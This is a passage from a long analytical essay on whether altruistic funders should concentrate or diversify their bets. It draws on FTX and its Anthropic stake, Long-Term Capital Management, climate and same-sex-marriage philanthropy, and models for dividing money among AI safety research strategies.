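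A federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction and an order to forfeit $11 billion in June 2026. He maintained that he could have repaid FTX's customers in full, but the court found this didn't matter given the "robust" evidence of his role in the fraud, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

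### What altruistic work lost

Wiblin had introduced Bankman-Fried to his listeners as the largest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. His foundation aimed to give away more than $100 million in 2022, and he hoped to reach billions a year within a decade. Nick Beckstead, who co-wrote the paper on reckless and timid theories, ran the foundation. Bankman-Fried thought he had more than a 90% chance of giving away at least $1 billion in total.

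The FTX Future Fund was the foundation's main grantmaking programme for longtermist causes, including AI safety. Its entire staff resigned when FTX failed (80,000 Hours, 2022). In their resignation letter, they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Charities that had already received money risked having to return it, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover payments made shortly before a company failed. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

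People had also made plans around money they had not yet received. Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience* that the effective altruism movement had "largely reoriented itself" around Bankman-Fried's promise to give away his fortune. He estimated that the fortune fell from about $15 billion to less than nothing in two or three days. Aaronson had been thinking of entering a Future Fund essay competition.

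The damage to the movement's reputation is harder to measure. Within a week of the bankruptcy, 80,000 Hours, which had helped to make Bankman-Fried famous, added a notice to the interview saying that it no longer endorsed presenting him as someone to emulate.

A donor who gambles and loses can harm other people as well as having nothing left to give. The usual argument for altruistic gambling counts only the lost donations. Suppose a donor can bet $10 billion double or nothing, and losing would also wipe out $8 billion of customers' deposits. If every donated dollar does the same amount of good, and every dollar taken from customers does an equal amount of harm, the donor needs at least a 64% chance of winning to justify the bet, rather than 50%. Counting the damage to trust and to other people's fundraising would raise that threshold further.

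### What happened to the Anthropic stake

In October 2021 an entity linked to Alameda committed $500 million to Anthropic, then a little-known AI startup, for about 13.6% of the company. The bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion to repay creditors. According to Singh's *Anthropic* (2026), the flotation price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion two years later.

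Any estimate of what the stake would be worth now has to account for dilution, because each existing share became a smaller fraction of Anthropic as the company issued new shares to raise money. The valuation in Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) implies that the stake would now be about 445 million shares, ten for each of the 44.5 million that Alameda originally received. At $83 each, those shares would be worth about $37 billion, or 2.5% of Anthropic.

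| | Share of Anthropic | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original purchase, 2021–22 | 13.6% | $0.5 billion |
| Sale by the estate, 2024 | 7.84% | $1.34 billion |
| Flotation price, November 2026 | 2.5% | $37 billion |
| Close of the first day's trading | 2.5% | $43.3 billion |

EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gives a much larger figure of $117.6 billion. That figure leaves out two years of dilution because it applies the 2024 percentage to the 2026 valuation.

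On these figures, Bankman-Fried's investment would have grown 74-fold in about five years, and the estate sold it for less than 4% of its value at flotation. The $37 billion would cover the shortfall in FTX's accounts more than four times over, or fund AI safety grants at roughly Coefficient Giving's 2026 rate for more than 30 years.

But the stake could not have saved FTX when customers wanted their money in November 2022. Anthropic had not yet released its Claude models, and nobody would have paid $37 billion for a small part of the company. An investor who might have to repay everyone at short notice can't count on an asset that takes five years to pay off, however good it turns out to be. An average of final payoffs leaves out this effect of ruin if it assumes that the investor will still be there to collect them.

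However, altruistic causes didn't necessarily lose the whole $37 billion. According to Basis Desk, the original $500 million came from FTX customers' deposits, so Bankman-Fried had no right to give the profits away. When the estate sold, the value passed to the buyers. *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) lists Jane Street, the Ford Foundation and an investment vehicle linked to Abu Dhabi among them. At least some of the gain will therefore go to a charitable foundation, though not one that Bankman-Fried controls.

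The stake is also an unusually flattering example to choose in hindsight. In 2024 the estate sold tens of millions of tokens of the cryptocurrency Solana at around $64 each. The tokens reached $293 in January 2025, which made the sale look terrible, but they were back below $70 by the day after Anthropic went public.

### Did risk neutrality cause the fraud?

Constantin thinks it "undeniable" that Bankman-Fried's beliefs led him to take large risks. For example, FTX borrowed against its own token, an arrangement that could collapse if the token's price fell. She also mentions Vipul Naik's broader criticism that the effective altruism movement encouraged young people to take risks.

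According to Naik, founders tend to become more careful as their company grows, partly because they now have a fortune to lose and don't need a bigger one. A founder who values each extra billion as much as the last doesn't have that reason for caution, and may see a bet with a $5 billion company much like a bet with a $5 million one. Naik thinks that without the argument for linear returns, Bankman-Fried would probably have stopped after Alameda's early success and given away what he had made.

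The $3 billion startup plan is the best evidence for this view. If Ellison's account is accurate, Bankman-Fried knew the plan could leave Alameda unable to repay its lenders, and chose it anyway. He had also said publicly for years that an altruist should make such choices.

Even so, the plan wasn't obviously right for someone who was risk-neutral about money. Suppose his companies were worth $20 billion and the plan raised the chance of losing them by ten percentage points. That would cost him an expected $2 billion, so the startups would have to be worth more than $5 billion on average to justify the $3 billion spent on them. The stake in Anthropic alone would eventually have been worth that much, but only if Alameda had survived to keep it. The startups would have to be worth even more if the losses of lenders, customers and charities were also counted.

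Several people made a similar reply about the fraud itself. One commenter on Aaronson's post argued that it was wrong even by utilitarian standards, because a utilitarian has to count the lost savings, the loss of trust in society and the harm to effective altruism. The commenter added that people should be suspicious when breaking an ordinary moral rule seems to maximise the good and also raises their own status. On this view, Bankman-Fried miscalculated, and someone who applied risk neutrality properly would not have stolen anything. This is a better defence of the theory than of teaching it to ambitious people, who may make the same mistake.

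Constantin also believes that Bankman-Fried miscalculated, but she says his mistake was to treat Kelly as a matter of taste. She argues that anyone who ignores vanishingly unlikely winning streaks should never bet more than Kelly recommends. This claim is too strong, because those streaks have a small but real probability over any fixed number of bets, and Samuelson's objection to Kelly still applies. Her point about diminishing returns is stronger. The Future Fund supported many small, new organisations, which can't absorb billions, so Bankman-Fried's own grantmaking was evidence against the linear returns he assumed.

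Bankman-Fried's rejection of ruin aversion doesn't explain why he used customers' deposits. Risk neutrality is a view about how much to bet, and a trader who holds it can go broke betting only his own money. Aaronson thinks Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk probably helped create the conditions for the disaster, but he distinguishes earning billions to give away, which he still considers very good, from lying and raiding deposits.

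Desperation could connect the two. Ellison testified that by 2022, taking more from customers was "the only option on the table" for repaying Alameda's lenders. A cautious person might also have been tempted in that position, but might have avoided it by borrowing less. Desperation can't be the whole explanation, though, because the $500 million for Anthropic came out of customers' deposits a year before the collapse, when business was good.

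Weak controls made the theft possible. Ellison said that she took every major decision at Alameda to Bankman-Fried, even after he had formally left to run FTX. Another of Aaronson's commenters compared FTX with Lehman Brothers, the bank that failed in 2008. American law required Lehman's US brokerage to keep clients' assets separate from its own, so the clients still had them after the bankruptcy. FTX's customers were more like the hedge funds that used Lehman's London arm. Those funds had no such protection and had to file claims alongside the other creditors.

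The Diff's *Money, Credit, Trust, and FTX*, a newsletter essay written soon after the collapse, considers how an idealist could have justified betting so much. One possibility is that Bankman-Fried saw himself as one of many altruists making long-shot bets, so that some would succeed even if he failed. That reasoning lets a small donor ignore risk, but it doesn't work for a movement's largest donor. As the essay notes, his failure also hurt others raising money for the same causes. Another possibility is that he saw the cryptocurrency boom as a brief chance to take money from speculators for charity. His bets would then not compound, so Kelly's reason for caution would not apply.

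The essay also suggests that his love of games may have taught him to treat honesty as one more resource he could trade away. This would explain the false balance sheets better than risk neutrality does, because someone can be willing to risk everything on a bet and still refuse to lie about it.

Some people doubt that Bankman-Fried believed any of it. Several of Aaronson's commenters thought the altruism was a cover for an ordinary scam. The Diff finds this less plausible, because he had written about utilitarianism for years before founding Alameda, and a simple con man would probably have stopped sooner or failed on a smaller scale. Aaronson at first argued that Bankman-Fried's commitment was sincere, but wrote a few days later that he understood Bankman-Fried's psychology much less than he had thought. In the 2024 podcast episode *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, MacAskill, who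 had introduced him to the idea of earning money to give away, still struggled to explain what Bankman-Fried had been thinking.

One case can't show how much his philosophy contributed. Many people heard the same arguments from 80,000 Hours and did not defraud anyone, and many fraudsters have never been interested in expected value. Estimating the effect would require comparing risk-neutral founders with similar but more cautious ones, and there are too few risk-neutral founders to do that. But one case is enough to refute the claim that an altruist who loses a bet can do no worse than give nothing. It also suggests a precaution that doesn't depend on knowing his motives. If FTX had kept its customers' deposits where Alameda could not reach them, he could still have lost his own fortune, but he could not have lost their money.

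## What happened in other cases of concentrated betting?

FTX's concentrated bet ended in ruin, but other concentrated bettors have prospered. Famous cases are a selected sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often concentrated bets succeed. People study the bankruptcies that frightened governments and the investors who became billionaires, and seldom hear of someone who bet everything on one idea and lost a modest sum. The same problem arises in philanthropy, where the consultancy Bridgespan drew lessons for donors from 15 initiatives that all succeeded. We can still learn from individual cases how a concentrated bet leads to ruin or survives a loss. Much depends on whether the bettors had borrowed the stake, whether they could try again, and whether anyone else was pursuing an alternative.

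### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions. It opened in 1994, and its partners included several eminent financial economists. One of them, Robert Merton, had written a paper with Samuelson criticising the case for the Kelly criterion. The fund earned about 40% a year after fees in 1995 and 1996, and almost 20% in 1997.

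Many of its trades were bets that the prices of two similar assets would move closer together. Suppose one bond is 1% cheaper than a nearly identical bond that is easier to sell. A fund can buy the cheaper bond and bet against the other, and it earns about 1% when the gap closes, whatever happens to bond prices in general. Because the profit is small, the fund borrows to multiply it. With positions worth 25 times its own capital, it earns 25% on that capital. But if the gap widens to 5% before it closes, the fund loses everything. An investor who made the same trade without borrowing would be down only 4% and could wait for the gap to close.

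According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors at the end of 1997. That left it with $4.8 billion of capital, but it apparently kept its positions as large as before. By the end of August 1998 it held more than $125 billion in assets, over 25 times its capital at the start of the year.

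On August 17, Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Investors around the world rushed into safe assets that were easy to sell, and the gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow widened. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, leaving it with $2.3 billion in capital. Its lenders and trading partners demanded more collateral, but its positions were so large that it could not sell them quickly without losing more.

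By September 21, LTCM was days from default. The fund estimated that its 17 largest trading partners could lose a total of $3 billion to $5 billion if it failed. Two days later, at talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 financial firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion of their own money in return for 90% of the fund.

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that LTCM had spread its money across markets but not across strategies. The fund had more than 60,000 trades in bonds, shares and other contracts across North America, Europe and Asia, and it maintained that its overall risk was similar to that of investing in American shares without borrowing. But most of its positions depended on the same gaps narrowing, much as 1,000 research projects can all depend on one assumption about AI.

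The Kelly criterion would not necessarily have saved LTCM. The fund's models underestimated the risk, so a Kelly stake calculated from them would have been too large. This error ruined the fund because it had borrowed money and could not wait for prices to recover. Other traders could not easily take over its positions because many of them had suffered similar losses.

### Betting on a favourable coin

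Victor Haghani, a former LTCM partner, later tested how people bet when they know the odds. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave $25 each to 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals. The players had half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that they knew had a 60% chance of landing heads. They could stake as much as they liked on each flip and keep whatever they had at the end, up to $250. They learned about this limit only if they placed a bet that could reach it.

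Seventeen players, or 28%, went bust, which the researchers defined as finishing with less than $2. Only 21% finished at or near the limit, with at least $200. The researchers' simulations suggest that a steady bettor would have done far better.

| Stake on each flip | Chance of reaching $250 |
|---|---|
| 5% of current money | About 70% |
| 10% to 20% | About 95% |
| 40% | About 70% |
| Everything | 13% |

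The last row is the chance of winning four times in a row. At some point, 18 players staked everything on a single flip. The average stake was 15%, below the Kelly fraction of 20%, but many players switched between tiny bets and huge ones. Some bet more after a loss to win their money back, and 41 bet on tails at least once. Five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, but one of them only broke even and another barely doubled his money.

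The small number of flips may explain part of the shortfall. There was time for about 300, but players averaged 119, partly because those who went broke or reached the limit had to stop. Someone who bet 20% of their money on each of 119 flips would reach $250 only about two-thirds of the time.

The limit also means that even a player who cared only about expected money should have bet cautiously. Staking everything each time would win $32 on average, compared with almost $240 for steady betting. The experiment therefore doesn't test risk neutrality against caution. A risk-neutral funder should likewise be cautious if their cause can use only a limited amount of money.

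The players were betting money they had been given, so going broke left them no poorer than when they arrived. But they couldn't start again, and had to sit out the rest of the half hour. Haghani and Dewey had the impression that the players would do better in a second game, but did not test this.

### Investors who concentrated and prospered

The economist John Maynard Keynes ran the endowment of King's College, Cambridge, from 1927 to 1945 with excellent results. Ziemba groups him with Buffett and Soros, who also put very large sums into a few assets. In September 2008, for example, one Brazilian oil company made up half of the disclosed shareholdings of Soros's fund.

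These investors also had bad months. Among the funds Ziemba compared over the period 1985 to 2000, Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, had the most large monthly losses and the most large monthly gains. Berkshire could wait for prices to recover because it had borrowed much less than LTCM and on safer terms. Ziemba puts its assets at about 1.6 times its capital. Much of the borrowed money came from its insurance businesses, which collect premiums before they pay claims, so policyholders could not all ask for their money back the way FTX's customers did.

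| Investor | Assets per dollar of capital | Loss on assets that would wipe out the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Hathaway | $1.60 | 62% |
| LTCM before it returned money to investors | About $17 | 6% |
| LTCM at the start of 1998 | About $26 | 4% |
| LTCM at the end of August 1998 | About $54 | 2% |

In the LTCM rows, the fund's assets are assumed to have stayed at $125 billion. The rows show how a fund can become more fragile without making new bets, first by returning capital to investors and then by losing it.

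A college endowment is safer still, because nobody can withdraw it in a panic. Keynes had learned the danger of betting borrowed money in 1920, when he lost more than he owned by speculating on currencies. Loans from people who believed in him allowed him to start again. But a second chance doesn't help everyone. According to Ziemba, the hedge fund trader Victor Niederhoffer has alternated between huge gains and disasters while staking far more than the Kelly criterion recommends.

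Skill probably explains some of the winners' success, but luck alone would produce impressive records too. If 10,000 investors each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about ten would beat it ten years in a row.

### Climate foundations and cap-and-trade

A foundation can spend years backing a plan that doesn't work, although a failed project can't make it collapse as LTCM did, because grants are not loans. In 2007 six American foundations sponsored *Design to Win*, a strategy for climate philanthropy by California Environmental Associates. It prioritized an international agreement and cap-and-trade laws in the United States and Europe. Cap-and-trade laws limit total emissions and let companies buy and sell permits to emit. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics To Reduce Carbon Emissions*, the foundation then made the largest grant in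 its history, committing $500 million to help create ClimateWorks, a new climate foundation.

The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, but Senate leaders gave up on their version in the summer of 2010 without holding a vote. In *Climate Shift*, Nisbet (2011) examined 1,248 grants worth $368 million that nine foundations aligned with the plan made between 2008 and 2010. Nearly half the money went to 25 organisations, 14 of which had led the push for cap-and-trade.

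Even so, the foundations had not bet everything on one bill. Only $39 million, about 11% of the grant money, went to grants that mentioned cap-and-trade, while $54 million went to projects that included energy efficiency. Nisbet thought the true figure for cap-and-trade was probably much higher, because many other grants supported climate or energy policy without naming a particular law. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* adds that the two largest climate grantmakers spent much of their money outside the United States, where the Senate's decision mattered less.

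The grants were more concentrated in their assumptions. *Design to Win* told funders that the necessary technology already existed and that a price on carbon would transform the world economy. Only $1.2 million went to projects about the government's role in developing new technology. If better technology had to come first, funding more efficiency campaigns and economic studies could do little to make up for that gap.

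People still disagree about why the bill failed. The activist Bill McKibben blamed its opponents' money, especially that of the US Chamber of Commerce and the Koch brothers. Nisbet replied that national environmental groups had spent about $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, compared with $259 million for the opposing conservative and industry groups. Pielke (2011), who had reviewed Nisbet's study before publication, described both sides as "Goliaths".

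The comparison is less clear than those totals suggest. Nisbet had to guess how much some groups spent on climate, assuming, for example, that it took up 80% of the Sierra Club's policy budget. By his figures, opponents could legally spend about two-thirds of their money on lobbying and political organising without limit, while environmental groups could spend only 19% of theirs that way. The bill's main opponents also outspent its supporters on lobbying across all issues, by $272 million to $229 million.

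In 2013, the political scientist Theda Skocpol argued instead that the campaign had relied on bargaining between environmental groups, companies and politicians in Washington, and had not built enough organised support across the country to overcome growing Republican hostility. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, also found that foundations had favoured "insider" groups. But a popular campaign might have failed too, because public concern about climate change fell as unemployment rose sharply during those years.

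Some people had pursued alternatives. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth did not support cap-and-trade, and several academics had called for a portfolio of smaller measures. After the defeat, environmental groups turned to fuel standards, state laws and limits on coal-fired power stations. The foundations still had most of their endowments and could change their plans too. *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course in a Changing Field* describes how ClimateWorks stopped trying to dominate climate philanthropy.

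But Congress did not pass a major climate law until 2022. That law relied on subsidies for clean energy instead of a cap on emissions, and Congress cut back many of those subsidies in 2025. The foundations could try again, but the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime was already in the atmosphere.

### The campaign for same-sex marriage

Another group of American foundations united behind a single plan in the same decade and achieved their goal, legal same-sex marriage. In 2004 they set up the Civil Marriage Collaborative to pool some of their grants for the cause. *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis, 2018) reports that the collaborative eventually gave $20 million directly and that its members contributed $153 million in all.

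The campaign for same-sex marriage began badly when voters in 11 states approved bans in November 2004, with an average of 70% in favour. Some organisations wanted to retreat. The following February, funders and leading advocates met in Denver, and within months they agreed on a plan. They would try to win full marriage rights in 10 states, civil unions in 10 more, and more limited recognition in another 10, while shifting public opinion in the remaining 20. They would turn to Congress or the Supreme Court only after winning in enough states.

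The plan had one goal but gave its backers many chances to reach it. They lost again in California in 2008, when 52% of voters approved a ban on same-sex marriage even though opponents of the ban had raised $44 million and supporters $39 million. In 2009 they lost in Maine and New York. After each defeat, they could still try in another state, or in the same state later. The climate funders, by contrast, needed a Senate majority large enough to pass one national law.

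The funders also learned from each defeat. After 2009 the Collaborative halved the number of states it supported and asked local groups for polls showing they had a realistic chance of winning. Researchers found that voters responded better to messages about love and commitment than to arguments about legal rights. In an earlier California test, support rose 11 points after a week of advertisements designed to create empathy for gay couples, but stayed flat in a comparison area. The campaign won all four state ballots on marriage in 2012, and in 2015 the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide.

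It is hard to say how much of this the plan achieved. Support in Gallup polls had already risen from 27% in 1996 to 42% in 2010. In Maine, support grew from 47% to 53% during 18 months of public education funded by foundations, but attitudes were changing elsewhere too. Soskis thinks the movement would probably not have won so quickly without philanthropic money, though he can't separate the effect of the grants from the wider change in opinion.

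The movement was also less concentrated than the Collaborative. The national groups had turned down the Hawaii lawsuit that brought the issue to prominence in 1993, so the couples relied on small local donations and a lawyer who charged half his usual rate. In 2009, activists outside the main organisations challenged California's ban in federal court. Nine major gay rights groups publicly opposed a federal lawsuit, and Tim Gill, one of the movement's largest donors, called the plan naive. The activists raised money in Hollywood instead, and their case restored same-sex marriage in California in 2013.

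That year the Supreme Court also struck down a central part of the federal law against recognising same-sex marriages. The plaintiff, Edith Windsor, had first approached leading gay rights organisations, which told her it was the wrong time. A lawyer then took her case for free.

These lawsuits succeeded, but the people who opposed bringing them had good reason to worry that losing in the Supreme Court would do lasting damage. In 1986 the Court had upheld a state law used against gay men, and it took 17 years to reverse that decision.

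## When survival is at stake, does it pay to concentrate or diversify?

Unlike the campaigners for same-sex marriage and the climate foundations, who could try again after a defeat, funders who want to prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone would have no second chance if they failed. That finality isn't enough to show that they should spread their money over several theories of victory, as a careful investor would. To see why, suppose for now that only two outcomes matter, catastrophe and survival.

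### Why attitude to risk drops out

Let S be the value of survival and C the value of catastrophe, with S greater than C. If a way of dividing the money gives a probability p of survival, its expected value is

C + p(S − C)

S and C don't depend on how the funder divides the money, so a risk-neutral funder should choose the division that makes p highest. Standard risk aversion replaces S and C with the utilities of the two outcomes, but the ranking doesn't change because survival still has the higher utility. Buchak's formula, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, changes the expression to C + r(p)(S − C). The ranking is again the same because r(p) rises whenever p does. For example, someone who squares probabilities scores a 58% chance of survival at 0.34 and a 48% chance at 0.23, so they prefer the 58% chance, as a risk-neutral person does.

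Making the catastrophe a thousand times worse doesn't change the ranking either. Each percentage point of survival becomes more valuable, but the same allocation still gives the highest chance of survival. The argument assumes that the funder can assign a single probability of survival to each allocation. A funder who dislikes unknown odds might accept a slightly lower chance of survival if it held up under every account of how AI will develop.

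When survival is at stake, diversifying is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of survival. An interpretability researcher (someone who studies what goes on inside AI models) made this point in a forum discussion of an essay that applied complex systems theory to AI safety. The essay warned that a field which puts everything into the option with the highest expected value will fail if that option does, a risk it said was well known in finance. The researcher replied that the analogy was mistaken. Investors diversify to reduce the variance of their returns, and will give up some average return to do so. People trying to prevent a catastrophe want to make it less likely, and probably don't care about variance.

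The reply is right about the two-outcome case, where minimising variance would be absurd because it can favour the plan that is more likely to kill everyone. If survival is worth 1 and extinction 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival. A plan with a 10% chance of survival therefore has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for a plan with a 40% chance.

One researcher thought funders should ask how much each extra person adds to a line of research, and where each person is most productive. If alignment research helps only once it is fully mature, the field might do best to put everything into the path most likely to succeed. The researcher still leaned towards a diverse portfolio, because early work in a subfield can show whether it deserves more people.

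The essay also had arguments that don't rely on finance. It pointed out that early AI safety researchers put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and neglected other kinds of deep learning that turned out to be at least as promising. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, similarly argued that if teams work under different assumptions, some of the research may prove useless, but at least one team is more likely to be right. These are claims about the probability of success, so the researcher's objection doesn't apply to them. Whether they hold depends on how the strategies are related.

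### Four ways to spend ten units

Suppose a funder has ten units of money to divide between strategies A and B, and nobody else funds either. In case 1, spending x units on either strategy gives it a chance of success of 1 − e^(−0.10x) for A or 1 − e^(−0.08x) for B, and one success is enough for survival. In the other cases, A has a 50% chance of being workable and B has a 40% chance. An unworkable strategy fails however much the funder spends on it, while spending x units on a workable one gives it a 1 − e^(−0.3x) chance of success.

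| Case | All ten units to A | Five units to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Both strategies are workable, and one success is enough | 63% | 59% |
| 2. Either may be a dead end, independently, and one success is enough | 48% | 58% |
| 3. As in case 2, but B is workable only if A is | 48% | 46% |
| 4. As in case 2, but both must succeed | 0% | 12% |

Case 1 is surprising because the funder should give everything to A despite its sharply diminishing returns. The first unit spent on A adds 9.5 percentage points to its chance of success, and the tenth adds only 3.9. Spending the tenth unit on B instead would add even less, 3.1 points. That unit would give B a 7.7% chance of success, about twice what it would add to A's, but B's success makes a difference only if A fails, and A has a 41% chance of failing with nine units.

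Falling returns to one project are a reason to fund another when the good from different projects adds up. But when one success is enough, returns to A can fall just because A has probably succeeded already, and if A has succeeded, the funder doesn't need B either. In case 1, each unit spent on A removes 9.5% of the remaining chance of failure and each unit spent on B removes 7.7%, so A is the better choice at every stage.

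In case 2, A may be unworkable however much money is spent on it. The tenth unit spent on A adds less than one percentage point, because nine units are already nearly enough if A is workable and useless if it isn't. The first unit spent on B adds 5.5 points. The best division is about 5.7 units to A and 4.3 to B, though it beats an even split by only a fraction of a point. It would be worth spending some money on B even if its chance of being workable were as low as 5%.

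Case 3 removes this advantage. If both strategies are workable, a unit does the same good in either, and if only one is, it must be A. The funder therefore gains nothing by spending on B. At the opposite extreme, suppose the strategies rest on contradictory assumptions, so they can't both be workable. The even split then gives a 70% chance of survival. Each strategy on its own is just as promising in all these cases, but the chance of survival from splitting the money ranges from 46% to 70% depending on how the strategies are related.

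A funder who can't tell whether the dead ends are independent should lean towards splitting. Splitting gains about 10 points if they are independent and loses less than 2 if B is workable only where A is, so it is the better choice if the chance of independence is more than about 1 in 7.

Case 4 might describe a method for aligning AI that is useful only if an international agreement gives developers time to adopt it. An even split is best here, even though A is more promising. The funder can't change the 20% chance that both strategies are workable, so the best it can do is give each an equal chance of succeeding if they are. The essay's complex-systems argument is strongest in this case, because the argument is that many factors multiply together to determine safety, and that neglecting one can make work on the others worthless.

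All these figures depend on the total that everyone spends. In case 2, if others have already put ten units into A, a newcomer with five should give all five to B.

### Dividing scientists among methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher studied a similar problem in science. He imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can analyse X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that the X-ray method is more likely to work. Every chemist sensibly chooses it, but only model-building could have revealed the structure, so they still haven't found it.

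Kitcher also had real cases in mind, such as continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had seemingly rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher thought this was good for geology, even if du Toit was unreasonable by the standards of the time.

One of Kitcher's models uses the same kind of formula as cases 2 and 3. If n people work on a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's intrinsic promise and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. With N people in total, the best number to assign to the more promising method is

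n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

For ten units of effort and the promise of A and B above, this gives 5.4 units to A. The community should divide its effort whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN. That is more likely when there are many people, the methods respond quickly, and neither method is much more promising than the other. If the field had only half a unit of effort, all of it should go to A.

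Kitcher simplified the algebra by assuming that the two methods can't both succeed. He expected this to make little difference, and he was right about case 2, where the exact answer is 5.7 units instead of 5.4. But the assumption overstates the benefit of diversifying when both methods have a good chance of success. In case 1, which falls outside Kitcher's model, adding the two chances after an even split would give 72% instead of the correct 59%, and the funder would wrongly divide the money.

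Kitcher's other model covers research that makes little progress until enough people are working on it. The chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. If a method needs m units to reach its full chance of success, p, then n units give it a chance of p(3n² − 2n³/m)/m². If A and B both follow this curve and their prospects remain independent, putting all ten units into A gives a 50% chance of success for any m up to ten. An even split gives 70% if each strategy needs five units, 52% if each needs eight, and 40% if each needs ten. The interpretability researcher had this kind of threshold in mind when suggesting that everything might belong on one path.

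Scientists don't usually choose projects to improve the community's overall chances, but Kitcher showed that ambition can lead them to divide their work nearly as well as if they did. Suppose each scientist wants a prize for solving the problem, and everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. A crowded method then becomes less attractive, because each person using it has a smaller chance of winning the prize. In the setting of case 2, ten such scientists would end up with six on A and four on B, which is close to the best division.

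Ambition doesn't help when B needs a critical mass of scientists, because the first to switch would gain nothing. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A large AI safety funder can similarly pay for a full team, but a small donor who wants to start a neglected line of research may have to wait until others are willing to join.

### Testing several approaches before choosing one

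So far the funder has had to divide the money once and for all. In a study for the RAND Corporation, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), the economist Richard Nelson considered a buyer who can try several approaches and then drop some of them. The study was meant to help the US Air Force decide how many competing designs to pay for. Nelson concluded that the Air Force should run projects in parallel when it wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which approach was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

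In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) works through an example from Nelson's 1961 paper on the subject. Each prototype of a fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force completes only one design, choosing a good one if it has any.

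| Prototypes built at once | Average cost | Average time | Cost if each month of delay counts as $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

Two prototypes are both cheaper and quicker than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from completing a poor design. Three are best if a month's delay is as bad as spending another $1 million.

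Scherer points out that Nelson left out an alternative: building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With up to three attempts, this costs only $80.4 million on average, less than building the prototypes at the same time, but it takes longer, at 65.7 months. If each month of development is counted as another $1 million, the total comes to about $146 million, more than for three prototypes at once. A funder who expects dangerous AI within five years faces the same trade-off. If each approach takes three years to assess, the funder won't have time to finish assessing a second after the first fails.

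The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, paid for parallel work on a huge scale. According to Scherer, officials initially backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, expecting each to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. Their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Gas centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the engineers couldn't make them work, and officials cancelled the plant less than a year later. If they had put everything into centrifuges, they would have had to start again in the middle of the war.

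Testing can also improve the odds in case 2. If spending one unit on a strategy reveals whether it is workable, and that unit also counts towards its success, the funder can spend one unit on each and then put the other eight into whichever is workable. The chance of survival rises to 66%, compared with 58% for an even split and 48% for backing A alone. In case 3, testing doesn't help, because it can never reveal that B is workable and A isn't.

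Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, give three reasons for parallel work: it can provide better information for a decision, keep options open, and hedge against a bad outcome. In this example, hedging accounts for the rise from 48% to 58%, and information and options account for the rest. Half the time, exactly one strategy proves workable, and the funder ends up concentrating all eight remaining units on it.

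The advantage depends on a reliable early test. An alignment method might work on every current model and fail on a much more capable one. If early results are weak predictors of final success, the funder can still hedge but can't count on learning enough to choose among methods.

### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme launched in May 2020, used both hedging and early selection. In his Senate testimony, *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* (Perna, 2021), the general who helped run it said that the team wanted two vaccine candidates based on each of four technologies, called platforms. That way, a safety or manufacturing problem with one platform would not stop the whole effort. The government also paid companies to start large-scale production before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked.

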